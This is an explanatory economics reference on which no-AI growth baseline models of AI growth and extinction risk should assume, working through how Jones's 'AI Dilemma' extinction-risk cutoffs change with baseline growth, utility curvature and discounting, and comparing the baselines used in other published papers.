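# Long-run economic growth without transformative AI: which baseline should models of AI growth and extinction risk assume?

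## What is a growth baseline, and what are the main candidates?

A growth baseline is an assumption about how incomes would develop without some policy or technology. Economists need one to estimate what that policy or technology is worth. Transformative AI is AI that raises economic growth far above its historical range, for instance to 10 percent a year or more. The no-AI baseline is the assumed path of income per person if nobody builds such AI, or if it arrives late.

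The choice of baseline matters most in models that weigh faster growth against a risk of human extinction. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles I. Jones models a society that can adopt AI or do without it. If it adopts AI, incomes grow 10 percent a year, but adoption carries a one-time risk that everybody dies. If it does without AI, incomes grow 2 percent a year and it avoids that risk. According to *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford policy institute SIEPR, 10 percent growth would multiply incomes more than 50-fold in 40 years, while US income per person doubled over the past 40.

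Suppose the slow future is worth 100 units of welfare, the fast one 105 if humanity survives, and extinction zero. If p is the probability of extinction from adopting the AI, adoption breaks even when 105 × (1 − p) = 100, or p = 4.8 percent. This is the extinction-risk cutoff, the highest one-time probability of extinction at which adopting the AI is still worthwhile in the model. The five-unit difference is the cost of caution, the welfare that society gives up by delaying or forgoing the AI. If the slow future is instead worth 95, the cost of caution doubles and the cutoff rises to 9.5 percent, even though the AI is no better or safer.

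### Income, productivity and where growth comes from

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a year. Dividing it by the population gives GDP per person, so a country with $1 trillion of output and 20 million inhabitants has a GDP per person of $50,000. Growth rates normally refer to real GDP, which is adjusted for inflation.

Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labor and capital. Economists compute its growth as the part of output growth that more machines and more hours of work don't account for. Jones (2015), in *The Facts of Economic Growth*, notes that TFP has long been nicknamed the "measure of our ignorance." If capital grows 3 percent in a year and labor grows 1 percent, with weights of one third and two thirds, the two inputs account for about 1.7 percentage points of output growth. If output grows 3 percent, the other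 1.3 points are TFP growth. That remainder includes the effects of new technology and of anything else that changes output without changing the inputs, such as people moving into jobs that suit them better.

Frontier growth is the growth of income per person in the most productive economies, usually represented by the United States. These economies can't grow by copying more productive ones, so their growth depends on new ideas. At 2 percent a year, a frontier income of $60,000 rises by $1,200 in the first year and doubles in 35 years.

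Poorer countries can add catch-up growth by adopting methods that already exist. If the frontier grows 2 percent a year and a poorer country grows 5 percent, the extra three points are catch-up growth. They last only until the gap closes, which takes just under 50 years for a country that starts at a quarter of frontier income. Actual catch-up is mostly far slower. BusinessDay's *… Says global growth to remain steady over next two years* reported that the World Bank expected income per person in developing economies to grow 3 percent in 2026, starting from about 12 percent of the advanced-economy level. At that pace, closing the gap with a frontier growing at 2 percent would take about two centuries.

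A level effect is a one-time shift in income, while a growth effect is a lasting change in how fast income grows. A temporary boost to growth is therefore a level effect. *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time* (Wynne and Derr, Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas) describes a scenario in which AI adds 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for ten years. Other things equal, income ends up about 3 percent higher than it would have been, and the gap is still about 3 percent three centuries later. If the 0.3 points never stopped, the gain would be 35 percent after a century and nearly 150 percent after three. More schooling also raises growth only temporarily. In an example from *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2022), each year of education makes a researcher 5 percent more productive, but this source of growth ends once everybody gets 20 years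 of education.

### Growth figures that look alike

Many published growth figures are around 2 percent, but they measure different things. The most common mistake is to confuse growth of total GDP with growth per person. Total GDP also rises when the population grows, so per-person growth is roughly total growth minus population growth. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Demographic, Economic, and Conventional Budget Outlook, 2026-2056* (2026) projects that US GDP growth will fall from 2.2 to 1.1 percent over those thirty years, and population growth from 0.47 to 0.08 percent. Per-person growth therefore falls from about 1.7 to about 1.0 percent, and slower population growth accounts for the rest of the fall in total GDP growth.

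The Congressional Budget Office makes the official projections for the US Congress. CBO (2026) projects that potential GDP, roughly what the economy can produce without overheating, will grow 2.1 percent a year until 2030 and 1.8 percent a year from 2031 to 2036. These rates are for total GDP, and with Penn Wharton's population figures they come to about 1.5 percent per person. Because the totals are close to 2 percent, they could be mistaken for confirmation of the historical trend, which is a per-person rate.

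World growth is a different quantity again. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast 3.1 percent for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), whereas the World Bank (2026) forecast 2.5 percent. The forecasts are four months apart, but much of the gap comes from weighting. The World Bank adds countries up at market exchange rates, while the IMF adjusts its headline number for lower prices in poorer countries, which gives fast-growing economies such as India more weight. World population is growing a little under 1 percent a year, according to the UN figures described in *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026), so the IMF's 3.1 percent works out at a bit over 2 percent per person. This resembles the American trend only by coincidence, since the world figure mixes frontier growth with catch-up.

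Another candidate is growth in consumption, the part of output that people enjoy directly and that welfare calculations use. The rest of output includes investment, and if investment's share rises, consumption grows more slowly than output. Suppose an economy consumes 70 of every 100 units it produces. Over a decade, output per person grows 2 percent a year, to 122, while the consumed share falls to 65 percent. Consumption per person then rises from 70 to about 79, or about 1.25 percent a year. The share cannot fall forever, so over very long periods the two growth rates should converge, and using one for the other is a reasonable approximation. Jones does this when he compares his 2 percent growth in consumption per person with the record of US economic growth. Growiec and Prettner (2025) model the same trade-off in *The Economics of p(doom)*, but their baseline without an AI takeover is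 1.75 percent growth in humanity's total consumption.

### Three candidate paths

The simplest candidate is steady growth of 2 percent a year at the frontier. US income per person has stayed close to this trend for about 150 years, and Jones (2023), in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, calls extending it a simple forecast that has worked very well historically. He also gives reasons for caution, which lead to the other two candidates.

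Growth would slow gradually if each advance takes more research effort than the last. Under the theory of semi-endogenous growth, incomes can then grow at a constant rate only while the number of researchers keeps growing. Jones attributes just 0.3 percentage points of the 2 percent annual growth since the 1950s to population growth, the only source that the theory treats as lasting. Much of the rest came from longer schooling and a rising share of resources devoted to research, neither of which can increase forever. Growth would therefore drift down toward about 0.3 percent, though the theory is much less precise about when.

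The same theory implies eventual stagnation if the population shrinks. With fewer people there are fewer researchers, so new ideas eventually stop coming and income per person levels off rather than falling. A shrinking population is now a realistic prospect. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the probability that world population peaks this century at 80 percent, and its central projection is a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, according to a summary by IISD, a sustainable-development institute.

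The table shows income as a multiple of today's. Every path starts with growth of 2 percent a year, compounded continuously as in the models (after a century of steady growth, annual compounding would give 7.2 instead of 7.4). The table includes two slowdowns because no single one is standard. In the formulas, t is the number of years from now.

| Path | Exact assumption | 25 years | 50 years | 100 years | 300 years |
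|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 2 percent a year forever: e^(0.02t) | 1.65 | 2.72 | 7.39 | 403 |
| Mild slowdown | Growth falls in a straight line from 2 to 0.3 percent over 100 years, then stays at 0.3 | 1.56 | 2.20 | 3.16 | 5.75 |
| Sharp slowdown | Population constant from today: (1 + 0.06t)^(1/3) | 1.36 | 1.59 | 1.91 | 2.67 |
| Stagnation | Population shrinks 1 percent a year from today: [1 + 6(1 − e^(−0.01t))]^(1/3) | 1.33 | 1.50 | 1.69 | 1.89 |

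The mild slowdown is only an illustration. Its 0.3 percent figure is from Jones, but the straight line and the 100-year period are arbitrary. The last two rows use a formula from Jones (2022), *The End of Economic Growth?*, with his estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find. He starts from 1 percent growth and gets final incomes 60 to 90 percent above today's. Starting from 2 percent, like the other rows, puts the ceiling at 1.91 times today's income. With a constant population, income reaches that level after a century and keeps rising.

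Both of those rows are pessimistic because they assume that the number of researchers stops growing or starts falling this year, even though the UN expects decades more of population growth and China and India are still adding researchers quickly. The ceiling also depends heavily on how quickly ideas get harder to find. If they were not getting harder to find at all, income under the same population decline would level off at 7.4 times today's level instead of 1.9 times.

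The choice of path seems to matter little for the first 25 years, because the richest world in the table is only about a quarter richer than the poorest. By year 300, the gap between steady growth and any other path is enormous, and the other paths differ from each other by much less.

### How income turns into welfare

The value of a 403-fold increase in income depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, which economists call utility curvature and usually write as γ. With γ = 1, the logarithmic case, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, so going from $40,000 to $80,000 is worth as much as going from $4 million to $8 million. With γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much welfare as the one before, so the total possible gain from growth is finite and the first doubling delivers half of it. Steady 2 percent growth doubles consumption in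 35 years. If γ = 2, then, most of the 403-fold increase adds almost no welfare, and the same is true of most of what a faster-growing AI economy could add.

The models also need a value for a year of life, so that they can compare consumption with lives. Economists infer this value from what people pay to avoid small risks of death. If 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, together they pay $10 million to save, on average, one life. Jones applies that $10 million to a 40-year-old with 40 years left to live, which gives $250,000 per year of life, or about six times average annual US consumption of $40,000. At that rate, a 1 percent chance of losing a year of life is as bad as losing about 6 percent of a year's consumption. A higher value makes extinction worse relative to the benefits of growth, which lowers the cutoff.

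Finally, the effective discount rate is the rate at which a model reduces the weight of future welfare after allowing for births and deaths. Births lower it, because more people enjoy each later year, and deaths raise it. In Jones's main case, the rate comes to 2 percent a year. At that rate, a year of average welfare a century from now has 14 percent of the weight it would have today, and all the years after year 300 together have 0.25 percent of the total weight. Growiec and Prettner try rates from 5 percent down to 0.2 percent. At 0.2 percent, more than half of the total weight lies beyond year 300, which is past the last column of the table.

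## How does the assumed growth rate change the cost of caution?

The faster incomes would grow without transformative AI, the less society gives up by refusing it, and the lower the extinction risk it should accept to adopt it. Jones proves this algebraically but gives numbers only for baseline growth of 2 percent a year. At that rate, and with a utility curvature of γ = 2, adopting the AI is worthwhile up to a 4.9 percent risk of extinction. For the same AI, the cutoff is 12.2 percent if incomes would otherwise never grow again.

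### The model and its formula

Jones adds up the well-being of everybody alive, year after year, and gives later years less weight:

U = ∫ e^(−ρt) · N(t) · u(c(t)) dt, from today to infinity

Here N is the population, c is consumption per person, u(c) is the well-being one person gets from a year at that consumption, and ρ is the rate at which the planner discounts the future. Consumption grows at a constant rate g. The effective discount rate is D = ρ − birth rate + death rate. In Jones's 2 percent, ρ minus the birth rate is 1 percent and the death rate is 1 percent.

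A year of life at consumption c is worth u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), for any γ other than 1. Being dead counts as zero, and the constant ū makes being alive better than being dead. Jones sets today's consumption equal to 1 and picks ū so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption, the figure from the previous section. With γ = 2, this gives ū = 7 and u(c) = 7 − 1/c. A person with today's average consumption gets 6 units of well-being a year, and someone who consumes twice as much gets 6.5. Well-being stays below 7 a year however much a person consumes.

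The integral then has a short solution. For γ = 2, welfare per person alive today is

U = 7/D − 1/(D + g)

With D = 0.02, the term 7/D equals 350, which is what welfare would be if everybody lived at the ceiling from today onwards. The term after the minus sign is how far welfare falls short of that because people are not infinitely rich. Faster growth shrinks this shortfall from 25 at 2 percent growth to 8.3 at 10 percent, so welfare is 325 without the AI and 341.7 with it. For other values of γ above 1, the formula is U = ū/D − 1/[(γ − 1)(D + (γ − 1)g)], with ū = 6 + 1/(γ − 1).

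If δ is the one-time probability of extinction, adoption is worthwhile when (1 − δ) × U(with AI) is greater than U(without AI), so the cutoff is:

δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI) = 1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9 percent

The cost of caution is the difference of 16.7 units, about as much well-being as a person gets from 2.8 years of life at today's income. Jones finds a cutoff of 35 percent for γ = 1.01, which is close to logarithmic utility, and 1.9 percent for γ = 3. These figures are from his 2023 working paper; the journal version is Jones (2024), *The AI Dilemma*.

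The role of the baseline is easiest to see in an extreme case that Jones also works out, a singularity in which the AI makes consumption infinite immediately. The shortfall with AI is then zero, and if the AI doesn't change mortality the cutoff simplifies to

δ* = 1/[1 + 6(γ − 1)] × D/[D + (γ − 1)g₀]

where g₀ is growth without AI. The fraction on the left is the share of the maximum well-being that people lack today, which is one seventh for γ = 2. The fraction on the right is how much of that lack remains, on average over the discounted future, if incomes grow at g₀. At 2 percent growth it is one half, so the cutoff is 7.1 percent. Since g₀ appears only in a denominator, raising it always lowers the cutoff.

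### Cutoffs at other growth rates

The table varies only growth without AI and keeps Jones's other assumptions: AI growth of 10 percent, D of 2 percent, a year of life worth six years of consumption, and no change in mortality. The 2 percent row reproduces his results for γ = 1.01, 2 and 3. All other cutoffs are this reference's calculations from his formula.

| Growth without AI | γ = 1.01 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
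|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 44.2% | 19.2% | 12.2% | 7.0% |
| 1 percent | 39.6% | 13.8% | 7.3% | 3.2% |
| 2 percent | 35.0% | 10.3% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 3 percent | 30.5% | 7.7% | 3.4% | 1.2% |

Lowering the assumed growth rate without AI from 2 percent to zero multiplies the cutoff by about 1.3 when utility is nearly logarithmic, by 2.5 when γ = 2 and by 3.75 when γ = 3. When γ is high, ordinary growth soon provides most of the utility that consumption can ever provide, so AI adds much more if there is no ordinary growth. When utility is nearly logarithmic, continued growth keeps adding utility, so an AI that brings 10 percent growth is very valuable whatever the baseline growth rate.

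For γ = 2, overstating growth by one point also causes a larger error in the cutoff than understating it by one point. If growth is actually 1 percent instead of 2, the cutoff rises by 2.4 points, while if it is 3 percent, the cutoff falls by only 1.5. So someone whose best guess is 2 percent, and who thinks 1 and 3 percent are equally likely alternatives, shouldn't expect the errors to cancel.

For γ of 2 or more, the baseline matters more than the speed of AI growth. Jones told Stanford GSB Insights (2024) that growth of 10 percent a year "would be just as good as a singularity." His figures for γ = 2 roughly support this: in a world already growing at 2 percent, going from 10 percent growth to infinite consumption raises the cutoff from 4.9 to 7.1 percent. But if the world would otherwise stagnate, an AI that brings 10 percent growth justifies a risk of 12.2 percent. Jones's remark does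 not hold for nearly logarithmic utility, where going from 10 percent growth to a singularity raises the cutoff from 35 to 93 percent.

### When the slowdown comes

The realistic alternatives to steady growth are slowdowns, although a constant rate forever is convenient to assume. The next table gives the γ = 2 cutoff for the four paths from the previous section and for two others: 2 percent growth that stops abruptly after 50 years, and no growth from today. All figures except the top left one are this reference's calculations. The right-hand column halves the effective discount rate.

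| Path of income without AI | Cutoff, D = 2% | Cutoff, D = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth of 2 percent | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| 2 percent for 50 years, then none | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| Mild slowdown, to 0.3 percent over 100 years | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| Sharp slowdown, constant population | 7.8% | 7.4% |
| Stagnation, shrinking population | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| No growth from today | 12.2% | 13.2% |

At Jones's discount rate of 2 percent, the cutoff rises by just one point if growth stops completely after 50 years. By then income has grown 2.7-fold, and people keep that income forever. Compared with no growth at all, the first 50 years of growth provide 86 percent of the welfare gain from endless growth. So whether growth can continue into the 22nd century hardly affects the answer, at least at this discount rate.

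On the sharp slowdown path, where growth starts slowing now, income after 300 years is 2.67 times today's, almost exactly the level at which the 50-year path stops. The cutoffs for the two paths still differ by nearly two points, because people on the sharp path wait centuries for an income they would otherwise reach in 50 years. Growth over the next few decades therefore matters most.

This conclusion weakens as the discount rate falls. With D at 1 percent, the stop after 50 years raises the cutoff by more than half, from 3.5 to 5.7 percent. At 0.2 percent, the lowest rate that Growiec and Prettner try, it raises the cutoff fivefold, from 1.0 to 5.4 percent. (The table holds D fixed along every path. A planner who counts heads would also discount more heavily if the population were shrinking, since fewer people would be around to enjoy the later years.)

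One of Jones's own results also depends on the baseline. He shows that if the AI does not lengthen lives, the cutoff falls to zero as the effective discount rate approaches zero, so that not even infinite consumption justifies any risk. He explains that an infinite future is then at stake. But if g₀ is zero, D cancels out of his formula and the cutoff stays at one seventh, or 14.3 percent, however much weight the distant future gets, even though an infinite future is still at stake. The results differ because a growing society eventually gets nearly everything the AI could offer, and a patient planner does not mind waiting, whereas a society whose income levels off never gets it.

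If income without AI eventually levels off at M times today's level, the γ = 2 cutoff approaches 1/(7M) as the discount rate goes to zero. For the stagnation path, which levels off at 1.91 times today's income, this limit is 7.5 percent. If growth never stops, the limit is zero, even if growth is very slow. The difference between slow growth and stagnation therefore matters a lot to people who give future generations nearly full weight, but it matters little at a 2 percent discount rate.

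### Delay instead of refusal

In Jones's model, society either adopts the AI now or never adopts it. He notes that it may be best to wait until safety work has reduced the risk, but leaves that option out. To include it, suppose society waits ten years, during which incomes follow the baseline, and then adopts an AI that brings 10 percent growth from the income level reached by then. With γ = 2 and D = 2 percent, and leaving risk aside, waiting lowers welfare by 5.5 units if baseline growth is 2 percent and by 7.6 units if it is zero.

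If ten years of work would remove the extinction risk entirely, waiting is better whenever the risk today exceeds 1.6 percent with baseline growth of 2 percent, or 2.2 percent with no growth. These thresholds don't apply to larger risks that the delay only reduces. A 5 percent risk would have to fall by about 0.9 percentage points (to 4.1 percent) to justify waiting with 2 percent growth, and by about 1.6 points (to 3.4 percent) with none. The required fall is smaller than the threshold in each case because, when the risk is substantial, waiting has the added benefit of giving everyone ten certain years before they face it.

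The baseline affects the cost of delaying adoption less than the cost of never adopting. Removing baseline growth multiplies the cost of never adopting by 2.5, but the cost of a ten-year wait by less than 1.4. Incomes have little time to diverge during a short wait, and much of the loss comes from postponing the AI's benefits, which happens at any baseline.

### Growth after the AI is switched off

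The paper also contains a simpler model, in which society chooses how long to run the AI. Each year of running it raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent risk of extinction. When society switches the AI off, growth stops for good, so the model's implicit baseline is zero growth without AI.

The best time to stop using AI depends on the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. One more year of AI adds 10 percent to consumption and carries a 1 percent risk of extinction, so it is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than 10 years of consumption. Today a year of life is worth six, and its value rises as people get richer. With logarithmic utility, it reaches ten after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the accumulated risk of extinction is one in three. With γ = 2, society should stop after 4.5 years, when consumption is 57 percent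 higher. If the risk is 2 percent a year instead of 1, the threshold falls to five, which is below today's value of six, so society should never switch the AI on.

Tom Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* adds ordinary growth of 2 percent a year after AI is switched off. In one case, this reduces the best time to run AI from 37 years to 15. A recalculation for this reference reproduces both numbers with γ = 1.01, AI growth of 10 percent, an annual risk of 1 percent and a discount rate of 5 percent. The accumulated risk that society accepts falls from about 31 percent to 14 percent.

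Baseline growth of 2 percent a year shortens the running time for two reasons. First, because incomes would grow by that much anyway, a year of AI adds only eight percentage points of growth, so the threshold drops from ten to eight. This alone cuts the running time to 19 years. Second, a surviving society now has a richer future to lose, which cuts another four years. A lower discount rate gives that future more weight, and at 1 percent the same calculation gives a running time of zero.

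Houlden also finds cases in which adding ordinary growth means that society should never switch the AI on. The recalculation gives this result for γ = 2 and γ = 3, with the other parameters as above, whereas in Jones's version society runs the AI for 4.5 and 2.4 years respectively. Houlden nonetheless describes the effect of ordinary growth as modest overall. That is fair when the AI brings 30 percent growth, since losing two percentage points lowers the threshold only from 30 to 28, but less fair for the 10 percent growth that Jones assumes.

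The same extension includes a six-month pause. Growth is 2 percent during the pause and after the AI is switched off, and 30 percent while the AI runs. The pause lowers the annual risk from 1 percent to either 0.95 or 0.9 percent. In most cases it reduces welfare, because it postpones the gains from AI. It helps only when curvature is low and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9 percent. Since baseline growth is 2 percent in every case, these results don't show how much a lower baseline would strengthen the case against pausing.

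### The baseline compared with curvature and longer lives

Curvature has a larger effect than any plausible change in the baseline. At 2 percent growth, raising γ from 1.01 to 2 lowers the cutoff by 30 percentage points, while going from no growth to 3 percent growth lowers it by 14 at most in the table above. The evidence on curvature does not settle on Jones's preferred range of 2 or more. In their *Green Book Discount Rate Review* for the British government, Freeman and Groom (2026) put the most likely range for the UK at 1 to 1.5 and recommend 1.25. With that value, Jones's formula gives a cutoff of 17 percent at 2 percent growth and 27 percent at zero growth. However, the recommendation is meant for ordinary public projects and may not apply to incomes 50 times higher than today's.

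Longer lives affect the cutoff about as much as curvature does. Jones considers an AI that cuts mortality from 1 to 0.5 percent a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The cutoff then rises from 4.9 to 29 percent for γ = 2, and from 1.9 to 26.5 percent for γ = 3. An extra year of life, unlike extra consumption, doesn't lose value as people get richer. Including longer lives also makes the growth baseline less important in relative terms. With γ = 2 and the lower mortality, the cutoff is 34.5 percent if incomes don't grow without AI and 27.9 percent if they grow 3 percent a year.

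Jones compares this AI with a future in which mortality never improves. A no-AI baseline for incomes thus comes with a baseline for health, and the health baseline can matter more. If ordinary medicine lowered mortality to 0.75 percent without any AI, the 29 percent cutoff would fall to 18.5 percent. (The model applies the lower mortality at once, in both futures, so this overstates what gradual medical progress would do.)

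Part of the effect of longer lives comes from population. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever, and his planner values every additional person. In another example, he holds the number of births per year constant and assumes nobody discounts the future. Doubling life expectancy then justifies a risk of up to 50 percent, so the result doesn't require endless population growth, though it does depend on valuing a larger population in proportion to its size. The pseudonymous blogger harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, tried other ways of valuing population size in a scenario where AI raises population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year. The cutoffs ranged from 8 to 52 percent. These are rough calculations, and one of them starts from a population of one, but the cutoffs vary much more than they do across growth baselines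 at γ = 2.

### The Ramsey rule and double counting

A change in the growth baseline often requires a change in the discount rate as well, and it is easy to make the adjustment twice or not at all. The link between the two is the Ramsey rule, named after the economist Frank Ramsey:

discount rate on consumption = time preference + γ × growth

Time preference is the discount on well-being itself because it comes later. The other term reflects growing incomes. If γ = 2 and incomes grow 2 percent a year, people a year from now are 2 percent richer, and an extra dollar is worth about 4 percent less to them than to us. Adding time preference of 2 percent makes the discount rate on dollars 6 percent. If growth stopped, that rate would fall to 2 percent.

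The British finance ministry sets its discount rate this way. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) starts with 1.5 percent for time preference, including 1 point for catastrophes and similar risks. It adds 2 percent for growth, with γ equal to 1, for a total of 3.5 percent. For effects on health and life, it uses only 1.5 percent, because additional years of life don't lose value as incomes rise. The difference matters for anything resembling extinction, because a life-year a century from now has 3 percent of the weight of one today at a constant 3.5 percent, but 23 percent at 1.5 percent.

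Freeman and Groom want to abolish the separate discount rate for health. They would express health benefits in money, let that value rise with incomes at about 2 percent a year, and discount it at the same rate as everything else. They point out that this barely changes the present value. Analysts have to account for income growth exactly once, either in the value of the benefit or in the discount rate.

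Jones's 2 percent is a discount rate on well-being, and his utility function u(c) already accounts for growth by making additional consumption worth less as consumption rises. Heal (2007), in *Discounting*, gives the general principle that a model of the whole economy should use the discount rate for well-being, while the rate for consumption suits small projects that leave the economy's path unchanged.

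An analyst who overlooks this and uses the Ramsey rate as D in Jones's formula counts the effect of growth twice. For γ = 2, where the Ramsey rate is 6 percent, the cutoff comes out at 5.7 percent instead of 4.9. For γ = 3, where the Ramsey rate is 8 percent, it comes out at 3.0 percent instead of 1.9. For γ = 1.01 the error goes the other way, and the cutoff drops from 35 to 23 percent. When curvature is high, the AI's benefits arrive early, so heavier discounting mainly reduces the value of the later centuries that extinction would destroy. When utility is nearly logarithmic, many of the AI's benefits arrive late as well, so heavier discounting reduces their value too. Because the direction of the error depends on γ, an analyst can't correct for double counting by always adjusting the cutoff the same way.

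The opposite shortcut, which is to skip the utility function, add up the AI's benefits in dollars and discount them at 6 percent, produces a larger error. AI growth of 10 percent exceeds the discount rate, so the present value of the extra consumption is infinite, and any risk short of certain extinction seems worth taking. This method wrongly values every extra dollar as if its recipients were still on the slow path. In year 50, consumption is 148 times today's level with the AI and 2.7 times without it. Using the slow path's discount rate makes that year's extra consumption worth more than 50 times as much as in Jones's model, which accounts for how rich people have become by then.

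In her survey *Discounting for climate change*, Greaves presents the Ramsey rule as a test for marginal projects, meaning those too small to change how rich people are. Tarsney goes further in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, arguing that over long periods a discount rate is at best a poor stand-in for growth and the declining value of consumption. For transformational projects, which may change the economy's growth rate, Freeman and Groom similarly recommend calculating welfare explicitly, as Jones does, rather than applying a standard rate.

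Their review also shows how a fixed official discount rate can hide an outdated growth assumption. They recommend lowering the Treasury's growth assumption from 2 to 1.5 percent, which is closer to the British record of the past 50 years. They also found that some departments already forecast a project's benefits using a different growth rate from the one built into the discount rate. A model of AI growth and risk would have the same inconsistency if it assumed stagnation but kept a 3.5 percent discount rate on consumption, since 2 points of that rate are there only because incomes are expected to grow.

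According to Freeman and Groom, the Treasury's 1 percent catastrophe allowance covers existential risk, mortality and obsolescence in unspecified proportions. A model that already includes the probability of extinction from AI would count part of that risk twice if it used the Treasury's discount rate unchanged.

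## What baselines do published AI risk models use?

Most published models of AI risk either assume growth of about 2 percent a year without transformative AI or include no growth path. The papers that assume 2 percent offer little justification for it and rarely test a lower rate. Jones's 2 percent is the US trend. Some other models don't need a baseline growth rate because they address a different question than Jones does.

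Growiec and Prettner come closest to his question, since they also work out how much extinction risk society should accept for faster growth. *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025) assumes that somebody will build advanced AI and works out how much to spend on making it safer. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares life expectancies instead of incomes, because Bostrom cares mostly about longer lives. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) examines whether growth itself makes a catastrophe more likely.

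Three other works don't calculate an extinction-risk cutoff but belong in the comparison. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, chart possible AI futures against the trend in world income. One of these comes from Korinek and Suh (2024), who model output and wages under full automation in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study how fast a regulator should let a firm scale up a technology that may turn out to be dangerous.

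| Work | Growth without AI | Region | Duration | Reason given | Effect of a lower baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growiec and Prettner | 1.75% | Not stated | Forever | Historical data | Cutoff rises |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | 2% | Technologically advanced countries | Forever | Central estimate in macroeconomics | Long-run survival may become impossible |
| O'Neill and colleagues | 2.07% per person | World | To 2100 | Trend of 1950–2024 | Chart shifts, policy argument doesn't |
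| Korinek and Suh | About 2% | World, as O'Neill and colleagues use it | Starting rate only | Starting point before automation | Lower starting point |
| Jones (2025) | None | US value of life | – | AI gets built anyway | No direct effect |
| Bostrom | None in the basic model | World | – | Compares years of life | Very small |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | None | – | – | Payoff without the technology set to zero | No direct effect |

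### A world trend of 2.07 percent

O'Neill and colleagues fitted a constant growth rate to world GDP per person. That rate includes catch-up growth, so it is weak evidence of whether growth at the frontier can keep its pace. Their trend line also continues to 2100 without slowing, although they cite steadily falling growth in rich countries as one reason to favor post-growth economics, which rejects GDP growth as a goal for those countries.

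O'Neill and colleagues start all their AI scenarios from this baseline. In the scenario taken from Korinek and Suh, growth rises from 2.07 to 18 percent over 20 years. Another scenario uses the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add a total of roughly 1.25 percent to US GDP over ten years. O'Neill and colleagues convert this into 0.12 percentage points of growth a year but keep adding it after the ten years end, which turns a one-time increase in the level of GDP into a continuing increase in its growth rate. By 2050 the gain is 3 percent.

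Their policy argument doesn't depend on any of these numbers. They argue that AI is more dangerous if it emerges from an economy geared to endless growth, and propose public or nonprofit ownership of AI laboratories and caps on resource use.

### Growiec and Prettner's 1.75 percent

Growiec and Prettner don't say which country or period their historical data cover. They acknowledge in a footnote that aging populations, diminishing returns to research and the cost of cutting emissions may lower growth, and that ordinary AI could raise it. They vary the AI growth rate from 5 to 40 percent and γ from 0.7 to 2, but keep the baseline fixed.

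The 1.75 percent growth rate also covers two futures, one in which nobody builds transformative AI and one in which people build it and stay in control. According to the paper, growth would be faster in the second. This matters because the extinction risk in the model comes only from an AI takeover, and the better the future with AI under human control, the less reason there is to risk a takeover.

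Their main result, for γ = 1.5, a discount rate of 3 percent and AI growth of 30 percent, is a cutoff of 0.28 percent. (One passage mistakenly gives 0.0028 percent.) Recalculating the cutoff from their formulas gives 0.38 percent if incomes would otherwise stagnate and 0.23 percent if they would otherwise grow 3 percent a year. Assuming stagnation therefore raises the cutoff by more than a third from 0.28 percent. Doubling AI growth from 20 to 40 percent, which they do test, raises it by less than a fifth.

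All of these cutoffs are tiny, though, mainly because of how Growiec and Prettner's formula values life rather than because of growth. In their utility function, well-being is zero at the minimum consumption people need to survive. The published cutoffs fit a starting point of about 47,000 times that minimum, which appears to be a rich country's annual consumption per person in dollars, with the survival minimum set at one dollar a year. With γ = 1.5, people today already have 99.5 percent of the well-being that consumption can ever give them, and a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption. Jones values it at six. With six in Growiec and Prettner's formula, the cutoff is 16 percent at their baseline and 22 percent under stagnation, so the choice of baseline moves it by six percentage points, compared with a tenth of a point at 430.

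Growiec and Prettner also calculate how late certain extinction would have to come for the AI to be worthwhile. In their main case it is 196 years, or 185 if incomes would stagnate without AI. The baseline matters far more with γ = 0.7 and a discount rate of 0.2 percent. Well-being has no ceiling when γ is below 1, and at 1.75 percent growth it rises faster than the discount rate shrinks it. The future without AI is then infinitely valuable, so no extinction date is late enough. If incomes stagnate instead, that future has a finite value, and the same planner would accept certain extinction after about 43 years in exchange for 30 percent growth. This is an extreme case, since they prefer values of γ above 1, but it shows how much the result can depend on assuming that growth continues forever.

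Their estimates of what society should pay for safety don't depend on the baseline. With γ = 1, for example, it is worth giving up 87.5 percent of consumption every year to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. That figure comes from comparing a world with safe AI to one with risky AI, and incomes grow 30 percent a year in both.

### Models that don't need an income path

The same is true of Jones's 2025 paper on safety spending, which sets today's income to 1, again values a life at $10 million, and adds nothing for the benefits of AI. In its main case, there is a 1 percent risk of extinction ten years from now, and spending can remove at most half of it. By then, today's typical 40-year-old would have 30 years left, worth about 120 years of consumption after discounting. Removing half of a 1 percent risk is therefore worth 0.6 years of income per person. After allowing for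 how well the spending works, Jones finds that society should spend 15.8 percent of GDP on safety each year for ten years.

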